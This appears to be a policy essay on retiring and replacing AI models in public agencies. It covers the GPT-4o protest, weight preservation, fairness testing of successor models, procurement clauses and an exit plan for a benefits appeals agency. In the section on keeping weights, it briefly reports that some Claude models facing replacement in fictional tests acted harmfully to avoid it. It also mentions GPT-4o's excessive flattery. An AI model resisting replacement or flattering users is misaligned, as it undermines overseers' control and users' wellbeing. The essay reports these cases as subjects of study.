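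The API followed a different timetable. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's own GPT-4o on 17 February. Two older, dated versions from August and November 2024 still worked in early December. They are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, a date that Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) confirmed on 4 December. Wu also notes that OpenAI never released a dated version of the later GPT-4o. Someone who wanted the model they had known in ChatGPT in 2025 therefore could not pin it, even with paid API access.

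In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined why people minded so much, using 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked its themes. About 13% of posts described dependence for work, such as a creative business built around the model's style. About 27% described attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 6% described both. Most posts described neither.

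Lai also found that 28% of the posts that mentioned losing the choice used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the rest. Posts that mentioned losing the choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. People may therefore object to a forced change for reasons separate from their feelings about the model. An agency could reduce that objection by consulting its referees and claimants before a change, even when the supplier has fixed the date.

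The 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post, so the 27% figure can't be generalized from the protesters to all ChatGPT users. Wu's larger collection has the same weakness, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages but only 6,270 authors. In it, just 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI is retiring on the same day as GPT-4o, so other researchers will soon be unable to repeat the analysis with the same model.

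OpenAI had reasons to want people to stop using GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering. It later admitted, in a statement Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a harsher argument, that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

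Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests treating it as grief over a broken attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That may be true of many people, but it doesn't fit those in Lai's sample who had organised their work around the model. The grief explanation also doesn't settle what OpenAI owed its users. If someone relies on a model in an unhealthy way, removing it overnight could hurt them more than a gradual withdrawal would.

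The case complicates the hope that users will push for more ethical systems. OpenAI said the newer model was safer, but pressure from users kept the older one in ChatGPT for another six months. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an analysis of users' reactions, warns that attachment to a model could lead suppliers to keep it in service longer despite known weaknesses. Yet the users were right that they had lost something, and OpenAI changed later models in response to their complaints, which seems to have improved those models.

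### Keeping the weights

A retired model can still be run by anyone who has enough computing power and a copy of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gives several reasons for handling retirement carefully. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Models may also have interests of their own, though Anthropic considers this speculative. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse behaved harmfully to avoid it, and Anthropic hopes more careful retirement will reduce this risk.

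Storing a model's weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers. It retires old models to limit that cost and free computing capacity for new ones.

Anthropic has treated Claude Opus 3 as a notable exception. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company formally retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and to API customers who ask. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character. The company also interviewed the model before retiring it, and gave it a newsletter after it expressed interest in continuing to write. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

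A supplier that preserves a retired model can return to it, but its customers can't. If the agency moves from Opus 4.1 to a newer model and finds a month after the retirement date that the new one misreads medical letters, it can't roll back. Anthropic still has Opus 4.1, but the agency has no right to it. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. That could help a large institution, if OpenAI agrees and the institution can afford it.

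The loss also affects people whose cases are already closed. A claimant who lost an appeal in March 2026 might persuade a court in 2027 that the model had a bias. By then the agency may be unable to run the old model on her file, or on a similar file with one detail changed, to check whether the bias affected the result. It would have only the records it kept at the time. Anthropic could in principle run that test with its stored weights, but its promise doesn't require it to do so for a customer or a court.

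Records kept with the supplier can disappear too. OpenAI gave about six months' notice that its tools for storing prompts and running tests would close on 30 November 2026. An agency that kept its test cases there would have to move them or lose the means to compare its old model with the next one.

### An end date without a decision

A retirement date, like a sunset clause, prevents indefinite use of a model, but it doesn't necessarily make the agency stop using AI for appeals. If the model retires from Microsoft's standard service and nobody acts, Microsoft will usually move the agency to a successor. A new model then drafts the agency's rulings without anyone having decided that a model should. A customer can turn off automatic upgrades, but then the system stops working on the retirement date. This is closer to a sunset clause, but dangerous for an agency with no other way to handle appeals.

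The timetable serves the supplier's needs. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI told developers that its 2026 shutdowns would "improve reliability and simplify model selection", according to a *Deprecation notice* on its forum. These are sensible reasons for a company with many customers, but they are unrelated to whether a fairer way of deciding appeals is ready.

Suppose the agency decides 1,000 appeals a month using a model that lasts 14 months, and a fairer method appears three months after it adopts the model. If the agency waits until the retirement date to switch, it will decide another 11,000 appeals the old way. In the case where no better method has appeared by that date, the agency still has to pay for a change, which may not benefit its claimants.

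A newer model can be safer in general and still be worse at a particular job. Suppliers describe their newer models as safer and more capable, and this may often be true. But Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), wrote that "it's impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially when customers have fitted their prompts to the old model's quirks. In autumn 2026, someone started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum asking the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement". A successor might be less likely to flatter a lonely user but more likely to misread a claimant with poor English. The agency can't know whether the successor is worse at its work without testing it on its own appeals.

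A forced change can still make a better method easier to adopt, because the agency has to spend money either way. Suppose a fairer method would be worth 10 to the agency and cost 12 to introduce. The agency won't adopt it while the old model keeps running. Once the supplier retires that model, moving to its successor would cost 4, so the fairer method would cost only 8 more and be worth choosing. But this works only if the fairer method is ready in time and the ordinary upgrade is fairly expensive. If the supplier makes the upgrade so easy that it costs only 1, the fairer method would cost 11 more, and the agency will choose the upgrade.

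## How can an ethically better replacement be recognised and approved?

When a supplier retires a model, it usually recommends a newer one and describes it as better. The benefits agency has to find out whether the newer model is better for its own claimants, and "better" can mean several things. It then has to get the replacement approved, which may take longer than the supplier keeps the new model available.

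### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose the agency is considering three changes: a new model that overlooks fewer medical letters, a rule requiring a hearing before any appeal is rejected, and a panel where claimants' representatives help write the rules for deciding appeals.

The new model would meet the agency's existing standard more often. The hearing rule would replace that standard with a better one, at least if claimants are owed a hearing. The panel might not change any rulings in its first year, but it would decide the standard by a fairer procedure.

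Each of these changes needs different evidence. The agency can judge the model by counting its errors, because staff already agree on what an error is. Counting errors won't settle whether to adopt the hearing rule, because staff would have to choose a standard before they could count errors. The case for the panel depends on who deserves a say, and even a fairly chosen panel could vote for worse rules.

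The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about both what the limits on Claude should be and who should set them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict what it can do with their technology. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that leaving such decisions to companies is a problem, but also that the Pentagon's weak checks on its own AI undermine its claim to be the only judge of proper use.

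### Values that change

An agency's standards can change while a system is in use. Van de Poel pointed out in *Design for value change* (2018) that people who design technology around ethical values had paid little attention to this. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2023) describes five kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example from the paper | Possible example at the agency |
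| --- | --- | --- |
| A new value appears | Sustainability in energy technology | A claim to have a human make the decision |
| A known value becomes relevant | Health, after noise from wind turbines affected people nearby | Claimants' mental health, after staff see how refusal letters affect it |
| Priorities shift | Car designers give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | Accuracy comes to matter more than speed |
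| A value changes its meaning | Privacy comes to mean control of data more than a room of one's own | Fairness comes to include being heard |
| A value gets new detailed requirements | The EU outlaws battery cages | A court requires refusal letters in plain language |

The agency would notice a court ruling at once, but it could easily miss a change in what people mean by fairness, because its model would still score just as well on the old standard.

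The paper recommends three design strategies. Engineers can make a technology adaptable, so that people can reconfigure it, or flexible in use, like a thermostat that people can set by hand. They can also aim for value robustness, so that the design is still good enough if people come to rank or interpret the values differently. To find a robust design, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest scoring each option against several sets of values and choosing the one with the best average. But an average can favour an option that is intolerable on one set. For example, an appeals process that scores 9, 9 and 0 averages 6, which is higher than one that scores 5 on all three sets. Requiring a minimum score on each set would better fit the aim of "good enough".

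Scoring options in this way is one response to moral uncertainty, uncertainty about what is right that remains even when the facts are known. Suppose the agency's director is 60% confident that only the number of correct rulings matters, and 40% confident that claimants are also owed a hearing. Acting only on the likelier view would mean dropping hearings for slightly more correct rulings. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue for weighting what is at stake on each view by one's confidence in it, where the views can be compared. If dropping hearings is 2 points better than keeping them on the likelier view and 10 points worse on the other, the weighted total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8, so on this approach the director should keep them.

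This calculation needs a common scale for views that disagree about what has value, and there is no agreed way to build one. An extreme view can also dominate the result even if the director thinks it is very unlikely to be right. It also isn't obvious why a public agency should use its director's confidence instead of its claimants', which is another reason to care about how the agency settles its standards.

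### Progress or fashion

A sceptic could say "ethically better" just means whatever influential people now prefer. Every generation judges earlier ones by its own standards, so the latest view always looks like progress. In the early 20th century, many American reformers and scientists considered compulsory sterilisation a humane advance. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, and states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

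This is a good reason for caution, but not for complete scepticism. Anyone who calls the sterilisation laws a moral mistake already thinks that some standards are better than others. A complete sceptic also has no more reason to keep the old standard than to adopt the new one.

It helps to ask what caused the change. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe values changing in response to new information, new experiences or new moral problems. The agency's staff have learned something if they discover that claimants with poor English are losing appeals they should win, but not if only the minister has changed. This test can fail, since supporters of sterilisation also cited new science, which was wrong. The agency should therefore also listen to the people who stand to lose from the new standard, since the people whom the states sterilised had very little say.

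### Comparing the old and new systems

If a replacement is meant to meet the same standard more often, the agency can replay past cases through both systems. It can also run both on new appeals and send referees only the old system's drafts. Replaying is quicker, but a new model's training data may include published rulings, whereas it can't include this week's appeals. Neither test shows how referees will react to the new drafts, so the agency also needs a small live trial.

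Recognising an ethically better replacement requires correct answers to compare both systems against. Experienced referees could provide these by deciding a sample of cases without seeing either system's draft. This would be better than using past rulings, which the old system helped to produce, or court reversals, which cover only the claimants who went to court.

Suppose they do this for 1,000 appeals, and the old system got 900 right. The new one corrects 70 of its 100 errors but makes 40 new ones, so it gets 930 right. If the two systems were equally good, a split as uneven as 70 to 40 would occur about one time in 200, so the overall improvement probably isn't luck. But the totals don't show that 110 people would get a different result, or who they are. In the table below, all 40 new errors affect claimants with poor English.

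| Claimants | Old errors | Corrected | New errors | Errors with the new system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 with poor English | 20 (10%) | 10 | 40 | 50 (25%) |
| 800 others | 80 (10%) | 60 | 0 | 20 (2.5%) |
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 70 | 40 | 70 (7%) |

The old system made errors equally often for claimants with poor English and for everyone else. Under the new one, a claimant with poor English is ten times as likely as anyone else to get a wrong ruling. An agency that looked only at the bottom row of the table would approve the new system.

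From the breakdown, the agency can also see that it would do better to keep the old system for claimants with poor English and use the new one for everyone else, which would get 960 appeals right and make only 40 errors. It would need a reliable way to identify these claimants, and legal advice on treating them differently. The old system would also have to stay available, which may not be possible if the supplier is retiring it.

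Staff should read the individual cases too, because the table counts every error equally. Wrongly paying someone a small sum is much less serious than wrongly refusing someone who then loses their home. Reading the cases may even show that the standard is at fault. Suppose instead that 25 of the 40 new errors involve people who missed an interview for fear of meeting a former partner. The agency's rules require refusal, but the new system allowed their appeals. If the agency decides that fear is a good enough reason, the new system's score rises to 955 and the old one's falls to 875. The agency should settle that question on its merits before it compares the scores, so that it doesn't adopt a standard only because a model happened to apply it.

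### A migration in practice

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint handled the retirement of Claude 3 Haiku. Verint used the model in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to help call-centre staff answer customers' questions from a set of documents.

Verint first vetted possible replacements for bias, privacy, licensing and cost, and rejected any that couldn't produce answers in the required format. It then compared the rest with the old model and dropped those that took much longer to respond, answered "I don't know" much more often, or were not clearly more accurate. Finally, it checked their style and chose a combination of models that covered all its regions.

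Verint used an AI model to grade most of the answers, and three people graded a sample by hand to check how far its grades could be trusted. On the company's own test questions, the best automated grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers, but also about 38% of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that this grader accepts has a 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375) = 71% chance of being correct. Casey and colleagues included this uncertainty in their comparison of the models. They estimated that the main replacement, Qwen3-32B, was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than the old model on these questions, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

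The human graders made mistakes too. One misread a document saying that a cap on benefits might apply to a pensioner's wife, and accepted an answer telling her it didn't.

Verint found that the old model's prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models, and none of its rewritten prompts was clearly better. This suggests that prompts may be less of an obstacle to replacing a model than one might fear. But Verint's task was fairly simple, and an appeals prompt with dozens of corrections for one model's faults might not transfer as well.

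Verint's method is a good way to check that a replacement meets the same standard at least as often as the old system. It has a serious gap for an appeals agency, because Verint considers bias only when vetting the models and then compares average scores. The new appeals system in the example could therefore pass. Verint also tested only in English, though its product supports several languages.

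The agency could fix this by rejecting any replacement that does clearly worse for a particular group. It would need enough cases from each group to detect a difference. A random sample of 100 appeals would include about 20 claimants with poor English, and a rise from two errors to five among them could easily be chance, so the agency should include more of their cases than a random sample would.

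### Measuring moral judgement

Verint could check an answer against a document, but no document settles whether a frightened claimant had a good enough reason to miss an interview. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such questions by scoring their reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 criteria from experts, such as whether a model noticed a relevant consideration. Results on mathematics and coding tests were poor predictors of moral reasoning. An agency therefore learns little about how a new model will handle the frightened claimant from a supplier's evidence that the model is more capable.

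In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The agency could still use the test by asking about the same appeal twice, once whether to allow it and once whether to refuse it.

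Even a consistent and sensible answer may be copied from the training data. Haas and colleagues (2026) argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* for testing whether a model gives good answers for morally relevant reasons. For example, the agency could change the claimant's reason for missing the interview and then, separately, her name. Only the change of reason should affect the recommendation.

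These tests can help the agency reject a model that reasons badly, but they can't help it decide which standard to adopt, because the experts who write the criteria have already made that choice.

### When a change needs fresh approval

Armed forces face a version of this problem when they update a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

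Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that the protocol doesn't define "new", so it is unclear when an updated AI system needs another review. Some military AI may not count as a weapon, means or method of warfare. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews includes existing weapons if a modification alters their function, but an update can change how a model behaves even when nobody means to alter its function. The reviewers also decide only whether a weapon is lawful, so a replacement can pass even if it is ethically worse than the original.

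The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Replacing a weapon's AI model could count as a substantial change to its algorithms, but the directive doesn't define "substantially". Smaller changes still require testing to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

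The directive also requires the officials to verify, before approving a weapon for the field, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Many systems don't need senior approval. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other equipment. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt. A senior official can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still says little about how it applies these reviews.

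These rules may not last, because NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year to keep pace with AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was due by early September 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, shorten testing or limit human judgement over the use of force. A yearly review makes the rules easier to improve or weaken. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the Pentagon could not rewrite them by itself.

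The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices before anyone makes them. Normally, a manufacturer that significantly changes a device has to apply again. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes they expect to make, explains how they will develop, test and release them, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

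Suppose a company sells a tool that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow it to release versions retrained on images from new scanners, provided they still find at least 95% of fractures in tests. A version that also looks for tumours needs a new application because it has a new purpose.

The agency's lawyers and security staff could agree to a similar plan. It might allow any new version of the model that makes fewer errors overall than the current one and no more errors in any listed group. This would work best for small updates, since it is hard to assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet. It would also favour improvements that the agency already knows how to measure. The plan could not cover the hearing rule, because the agency can't set a pass mark for a standard it hasn't thought of.

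### Approval times and model lifetimes

When the Pentagon was removing Claude, a contractor estimated that recertification would take 12 to 18 months, which wasn't unusual. Kane and Chaudhry give the same range for a single security authorisation, and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported one taking less than six months. Changing only the model may be quicker, as it was with Claude. But Casey and colleagues report having to migrate roughly every 12 months.

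The table below applies this to a model that lasts 14 months, assuming approval starts on its release day and the supplier gives 60 days' notice of retirement.

| Approval time | Time in use | Latest start for approving a successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 13 months | 1 month after the notice |
| 6 months | 8 months | 4 months before the notice |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months before the notice |
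| 18 months | None | 16 months before the notice |

If each approval takes a year, the agency could avoid a gap only by starting the approval of a new model every two months, with about six approvals running at once. In practice, it would probably use unapproved models or no model at all.

One response is to approve models faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of release, and a department board can waive many of the department's requirements. Kane and Chaudhry object to speeding up every check equally. They would let security staff provisionally approve rapidly changing models and then monitor them continuously. A separate, independent team would still have to test whether each model does what its supplier claims. Their example is Maven, which identified objects correctly 60% of the time in 2024 tests, compared with 84% for human analysts.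 No independent test has shown whether that gap has closed.

Their proposal carries some security risk, because a model could be running on a network before anyone finds a weakness in it. It also requires more testers than the Pentagon has. Without them, the independent test would either become a formality or cause the same delay as before. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the distinction between a secure model and an accurate one doesn't depend on the institute's views.

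In the appeals example, both delaying approval and rushing it can lead to wrong rulings. With 1,000 appeals a month, the new system would make 30 fewer errors a month, so a year's delay would mean 360 avoidable wrong rulings. If the agency approves the system after a month without checking each group, there would be 330 fewer errors overall during the rest of the year, but claimants with poor English would face 330 more while the rest would face 660 fewer. Checking the groups might take a few weeks if the agency has already collected the cases. The agency would do better to save time by cutting paperwork that repeats earlier reviews.

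The other response is to use versions that last longer. A supplier could promise, for a fee, to run a model for three years, which would leave two years of use if approval takes one. The agency could also run a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Qwen3-32B, for as long as it likes, but it would then have to pay for the computers and handle security itself.

The agency would also be slower to benefit from better models. After spending a year on approval, it might put off repeating the process when a fairer model appeared, and without a retirement date it would not have to look for one. A long-lived version is more useful if the agency keeps testing alternatives while that version runs, because it can then finish a proper comparison without a 60-day deadline.

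Neither response helps much with the hearing rule. The agency could introduce hearings while keeping the same model, so it wouldn't have to wait for a supplier or a security review. But it would still have to find rooms and staff, and probably change its regulations, and approving models faster wouldn't shorten that work.

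## What should be built in before deployment, and what should stay fixed?

The agency can do some of this slow work before it launches a model, while suppliers are still competing and no staff depend on the system. It should first check that it needs a model. Goussac and Boulanin advise armed forces to ask, before buying military AI, whether they could achieve the same thing without it. For the agency, that might mean hiring referees or rewriting a confusing rule that causes many of the appeals. Goussac and Boulanin also warn that safeguards may be difficult to add later if the buyer leaves them out of its original requirements.

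If the agency still wants to use the model, it needs to prepare ways to stop using it. It also needs to protect some of the claimants' safeguards from officials who may later find them inconvenient.

### Two conditions for changing course

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews research on how public institutions keep control of technology they depend on, and proposes two conditions that are useful here. "Authoritative corrigibility" means that well-founded evidence of a problem reaches someone who can change what the institution does. This requires a way to record the evidence, access to the responsible person, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the power to carry out the decision. "Retained option value" means that a workable alternative survives after the institution has committed itself. Tran uses the phrase for the practical alternatives themselves, while economists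 use it for their value.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order staff to stop using an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to provide the service without it. In the other, switching would be easy, but nobody is required to consider evidence that the system is failing. A benefits agency with seven referees and a growing queue is like the first hospital. It would be like the second if it had a spare model ready but sent its referees' complaints to the supplier's help desk.

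An institution can keep a system after reviewing it and still meet the first condition, as long as it records its reasons and can revisit the decision. Changing suppliers may not show that the institution has learned anything, because a price rise could have caused the change.

Tran also ranks the evidence that an institution has a real alternative to a system. A migration that staff have tested, a funded continuity plan, and people who still know how to do the work are stronger evidence than a list of other suppliers or a contractual right to terminate. By this standard, many institutions have only weak evidence for their belief that they can leave a system. Tran's framework has three more conditions: keeping knowledge, passing it between institutions, and protecting people who raise problems. Nobody has tested whether an institution needs all five conditions.

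### Technical measures

An abstraction layer saves rewriting when a model changes, but it takes engineering time to build and may rule out features that only one supplier offers. Programmers who already had one did not migrate any earlier, so the agency shouldn't treat it as an exit plan. In *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026) think most teams can't maintain two complete development systems, and advise putting the effort into the point where work leaves one supplier's software. For the agency, this could mean requiring every model to produce draft rulings in the same format.

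Bright and colleagues say that military programmes have become independent of suppliers without losing effectiveness. Their best figure comes from a Pentagon data system that ran on several suppliers' platforms and was available more than 99.5% of the time. But they give no figure for a comparable system tied to one supplier, and they don't report what the independence cost. Some of them work for a contractor, which further weakens their case studies as evidence.

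A pinned version works only until the supplier retires it. An agency that holds the weights avoids that limit but has to run the model itself, and federal buyers may also face a legal obstacle. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, issued a standard contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause eases its rules on foreign control for models released with their code and training data as well as their weights, but not for models released with only their weights. That could be a problem for Qwen3-32B, Verint's chosen replacement, because the Chinese company Alibaba makes it.

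If the agency keeps records in an open format, a new supplier can take over and the agency can find people whom a faulty model has harmed. For each appeal, it should keep the file as the model received it, the prompt, the model version, the draft and the referee's final ruling. The main drawbacks are the cost of storage and the risk of a leak, since the files contain medical letters. Bright and colleagues cite a survey of 114 cloud-computing customers which found that the best protection against lock-in was a combination of contract terms and suppliers that use standard formats. Such a survey is better evidence of what customers believe than of how much they saved.

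If the agency owns a test set, it can check a supplier's claim that a new model is better. The test cases should resemble current appeals, and the supplier should never see them, or it could tune its model to pass. Goussac and Boulanin likewise argue that buyers need their own testers, or outside ones they trust, because a supplier's assurance proves little by itself. Building the set takes referees' time, and the agency has to refresh it as the law and the claimants change.

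### Contractual measures

The main US federal rules on buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) still listed them as the federal guidance in July 2026. They cover federal agency contracts put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and extensions of older contracts from the same date. They exclude national security systems, which probably include the classified networks where the Pentagon used Claude. They don't bind state agencies, but a state can copy them.

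The memorandum requires contracts to protect against lock-in through measures such as help with passing on knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. Agencies must test systems independently on their own data, and suppliers must give them the access and time to do so. The memorandum only encourages agencies to require a supplier to restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. Agencies should also set criteria for ending a system's use "where practicable".

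Lock-in may cost an agency money even if it never switches vendors. Bright and colleagues give the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which in 2021 paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, because it expected switching to cost even more.

Staff may have spent years correcting the agency's prompts, so the agency should own them as well as its data. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June 2026 draft of GSA's clause defined government data as everything an agency submits to a model and everything the model generates for it. That definition would include prompts. The draft also gave the government ownership of custom developments and barred suppliers from training on its data, according to PubK Group, which covers government contracting. GSA revised the draft before issuing it, so anyone copying these terms should check the final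 wording.

Bright and colleagues go further and suggest demanding the weights of any model a supplier trains on government data. A supplier might agree to this for a small model built for one customer, but it is much less likely to hand over a commercial model it has fine-tuned. The agency should therefore at least secure the training examples, which it could use with another model.

Agencies may also need help with transition, because only the old supplier may know how the system works. This help can be expensive, and GSA's clause limits how much the government can recover. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value towards shutting the system down. On a $400,000 order, that is $100,000, so if removing the system cost $250,000, the agency would have to find the other $150,000 while also paying for a replacement.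 The agency should get a price for this help before signing, as it should for the export of its records.

A right to freeze or restore a version protects the agency from a bad update. GSA's clause doesn't include that right, but it lets the government suspend a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. Suppliers must also report within seven days any change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. If a supplier takes the full week, the agency may already have decided 250 appeals with the worse model.

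The blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Law Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy another part of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the right to test it. Early access matters because 60 days' notice of a model's retirement is of little use if the agency can try the replacement for only the last ten. The supplier may charge more for running both models at once.

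An expiry date in the contract works like a sunset clause and carries the same risk of a higher price. M-25-22 lists some reasons to reconsider a system earlier: changes in its cost or performance, the agency's needs, or the supplier's terms. It doesn't mention a fairer method becoming available, so an agency that has adopted its model provisionally should add that reason.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of these terms work. GSA's clause took effect only on 19 October 2026, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause includes changes industry groups had requested. Contract terms also need people who understand them, and Bright and colleagues say many contracting officers lack the technical knowledge. They cite research on AI procurement checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, which concluded that checklists need trained experts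 to apply them and shouldn't exempt small contracts or systems built in-house.

### Organisational measures

One named person should be able to withdraw the model without asking the managers who bought it. This prevents delays when people see a problem but aren't sure who should decide. Goussac and Boulanin want clear responsibility for the same reason, and warn that frequent updates can make it unclear who is responsible. The salary cost is small, but withdrawing the model over a false alarm is expensive. Staff also need protection when they report problems. Tran cites research on AI ethics staff in companies, who may recognise risks but have no power over decisions and may suffer personally for speaking up.

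Before launch, the agency should agree on which events will trigger a review. These might include a court ruling that could affect other claimants, notice of a new model version, a fairer method passing a trial elsewhere, or a large difference between appeals decided with and without the model. Doing so takes little effort and makes the agency less likely to explain away bad results once it depends on the system.

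Referees who regularly work without AI stay able to do so. Research on colonoscopy conflicts on how much skill people lose when they use AI, so the agency can't be sure how much practice referees need. Whatever the answer, unaided work also keeps some referees available if the model fails and provides appeals decided without AI to compare with the model's.

A rehearsal tests the other preparations together. Once an organisation has standardised its systems, which Bright and colleagues expect to take at least 18 months, they recommend that it practise switching suppliers every quarter. Their exercise is mainly technical, so the agency should also practise working with no model at all. Only that will show whether the case software still runs and whether the reserve staff can be reached.

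In November 2025 the Pentagon made another form of preparation compulsory when Hegseth told defence contractors to keep at least two qualified sources for critical parts of their programmes. Two sources are more useful than one only if the buyer has approved and tested both, so the plan below budgets for a second model.

### An exit plan for the benefits agency

This plan uses the agency's earlier figures of 1,000 appeals a month, with a referee deciding four a day unaided or eight with the model's drafts. It also assumes each referee works 240 days a year and costs $100,000. All these numbers are illustrative.

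Seven referees stay on appeals. The other six move to vacant jobs elsewhere in the agency and act as a reserve. Each of the seven works without the model one day a week, and each reserve referee decides appeals without it two days a month. Together, the 13 referees decide 160 appeals a month (16%) without the model, and can decide up to 1,056 in total. The agency can therefore keep all 13 in practice without creating a queue.

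A computer selects the unaided appeals at random, so the agency can compare the results fairly. If claimants win about 35% of appeals, three months of results would be enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points between the win rates of aided and unaided appeals. For claimants with poor English, who make up a fifth of the total, the difference would have to be about 10 points. A difference wouldn't show which set of rulings was right, but it would be a good reason for a review.

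| Preparation | Staff days a year | Cost a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve referees decide appeals two days a month | 144 | $60,000 |
| A second referee decides 400 of the unaided appeals again, for the test set | 100 | $42,000 |
| Four rehearsal days without the model | 24 | $10,000 |
| A second model, kept tested and approved | – | $60,000 |
| Records stored and exported in an open format | – | $20,000 |
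| Total | 268 | $192,000 |

Moving six referees to other work saves $600,000 a year. Preparation uses about a third of that, and the agency has to pay for the model out of the remaining $408,000. Whether the preparation is worth the money depends on the chance of a better method and the gain from it, as in the two-period example, but the plan also prepares the agency for a faulty model or a supplier that suddenly withdraws.

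Now suppose the chief referee, who has the power to withdraw the model, learns that it has been ignoring late medical letters.

| Time | Who decides | What happens | Appeals waiting at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | Chief referee | Switches off the drafts, preserves the records, returns unsigned drafts to the queue and calls in the reserve | 22 |
| First week | Chief referee | Seven referees work unaided, taking people who could lose their homes first | 110 |
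| First month | Chief referee, with the agency's lawyers | All 13 referees decide appeals; lawyers identify affected claimants; testers try the second model | 80 |
| First quarter | Agency director, after an outside auditor's report | The agency adopts the second model, repairs the first or returns to human decision, and publishes its reasons | 0 |

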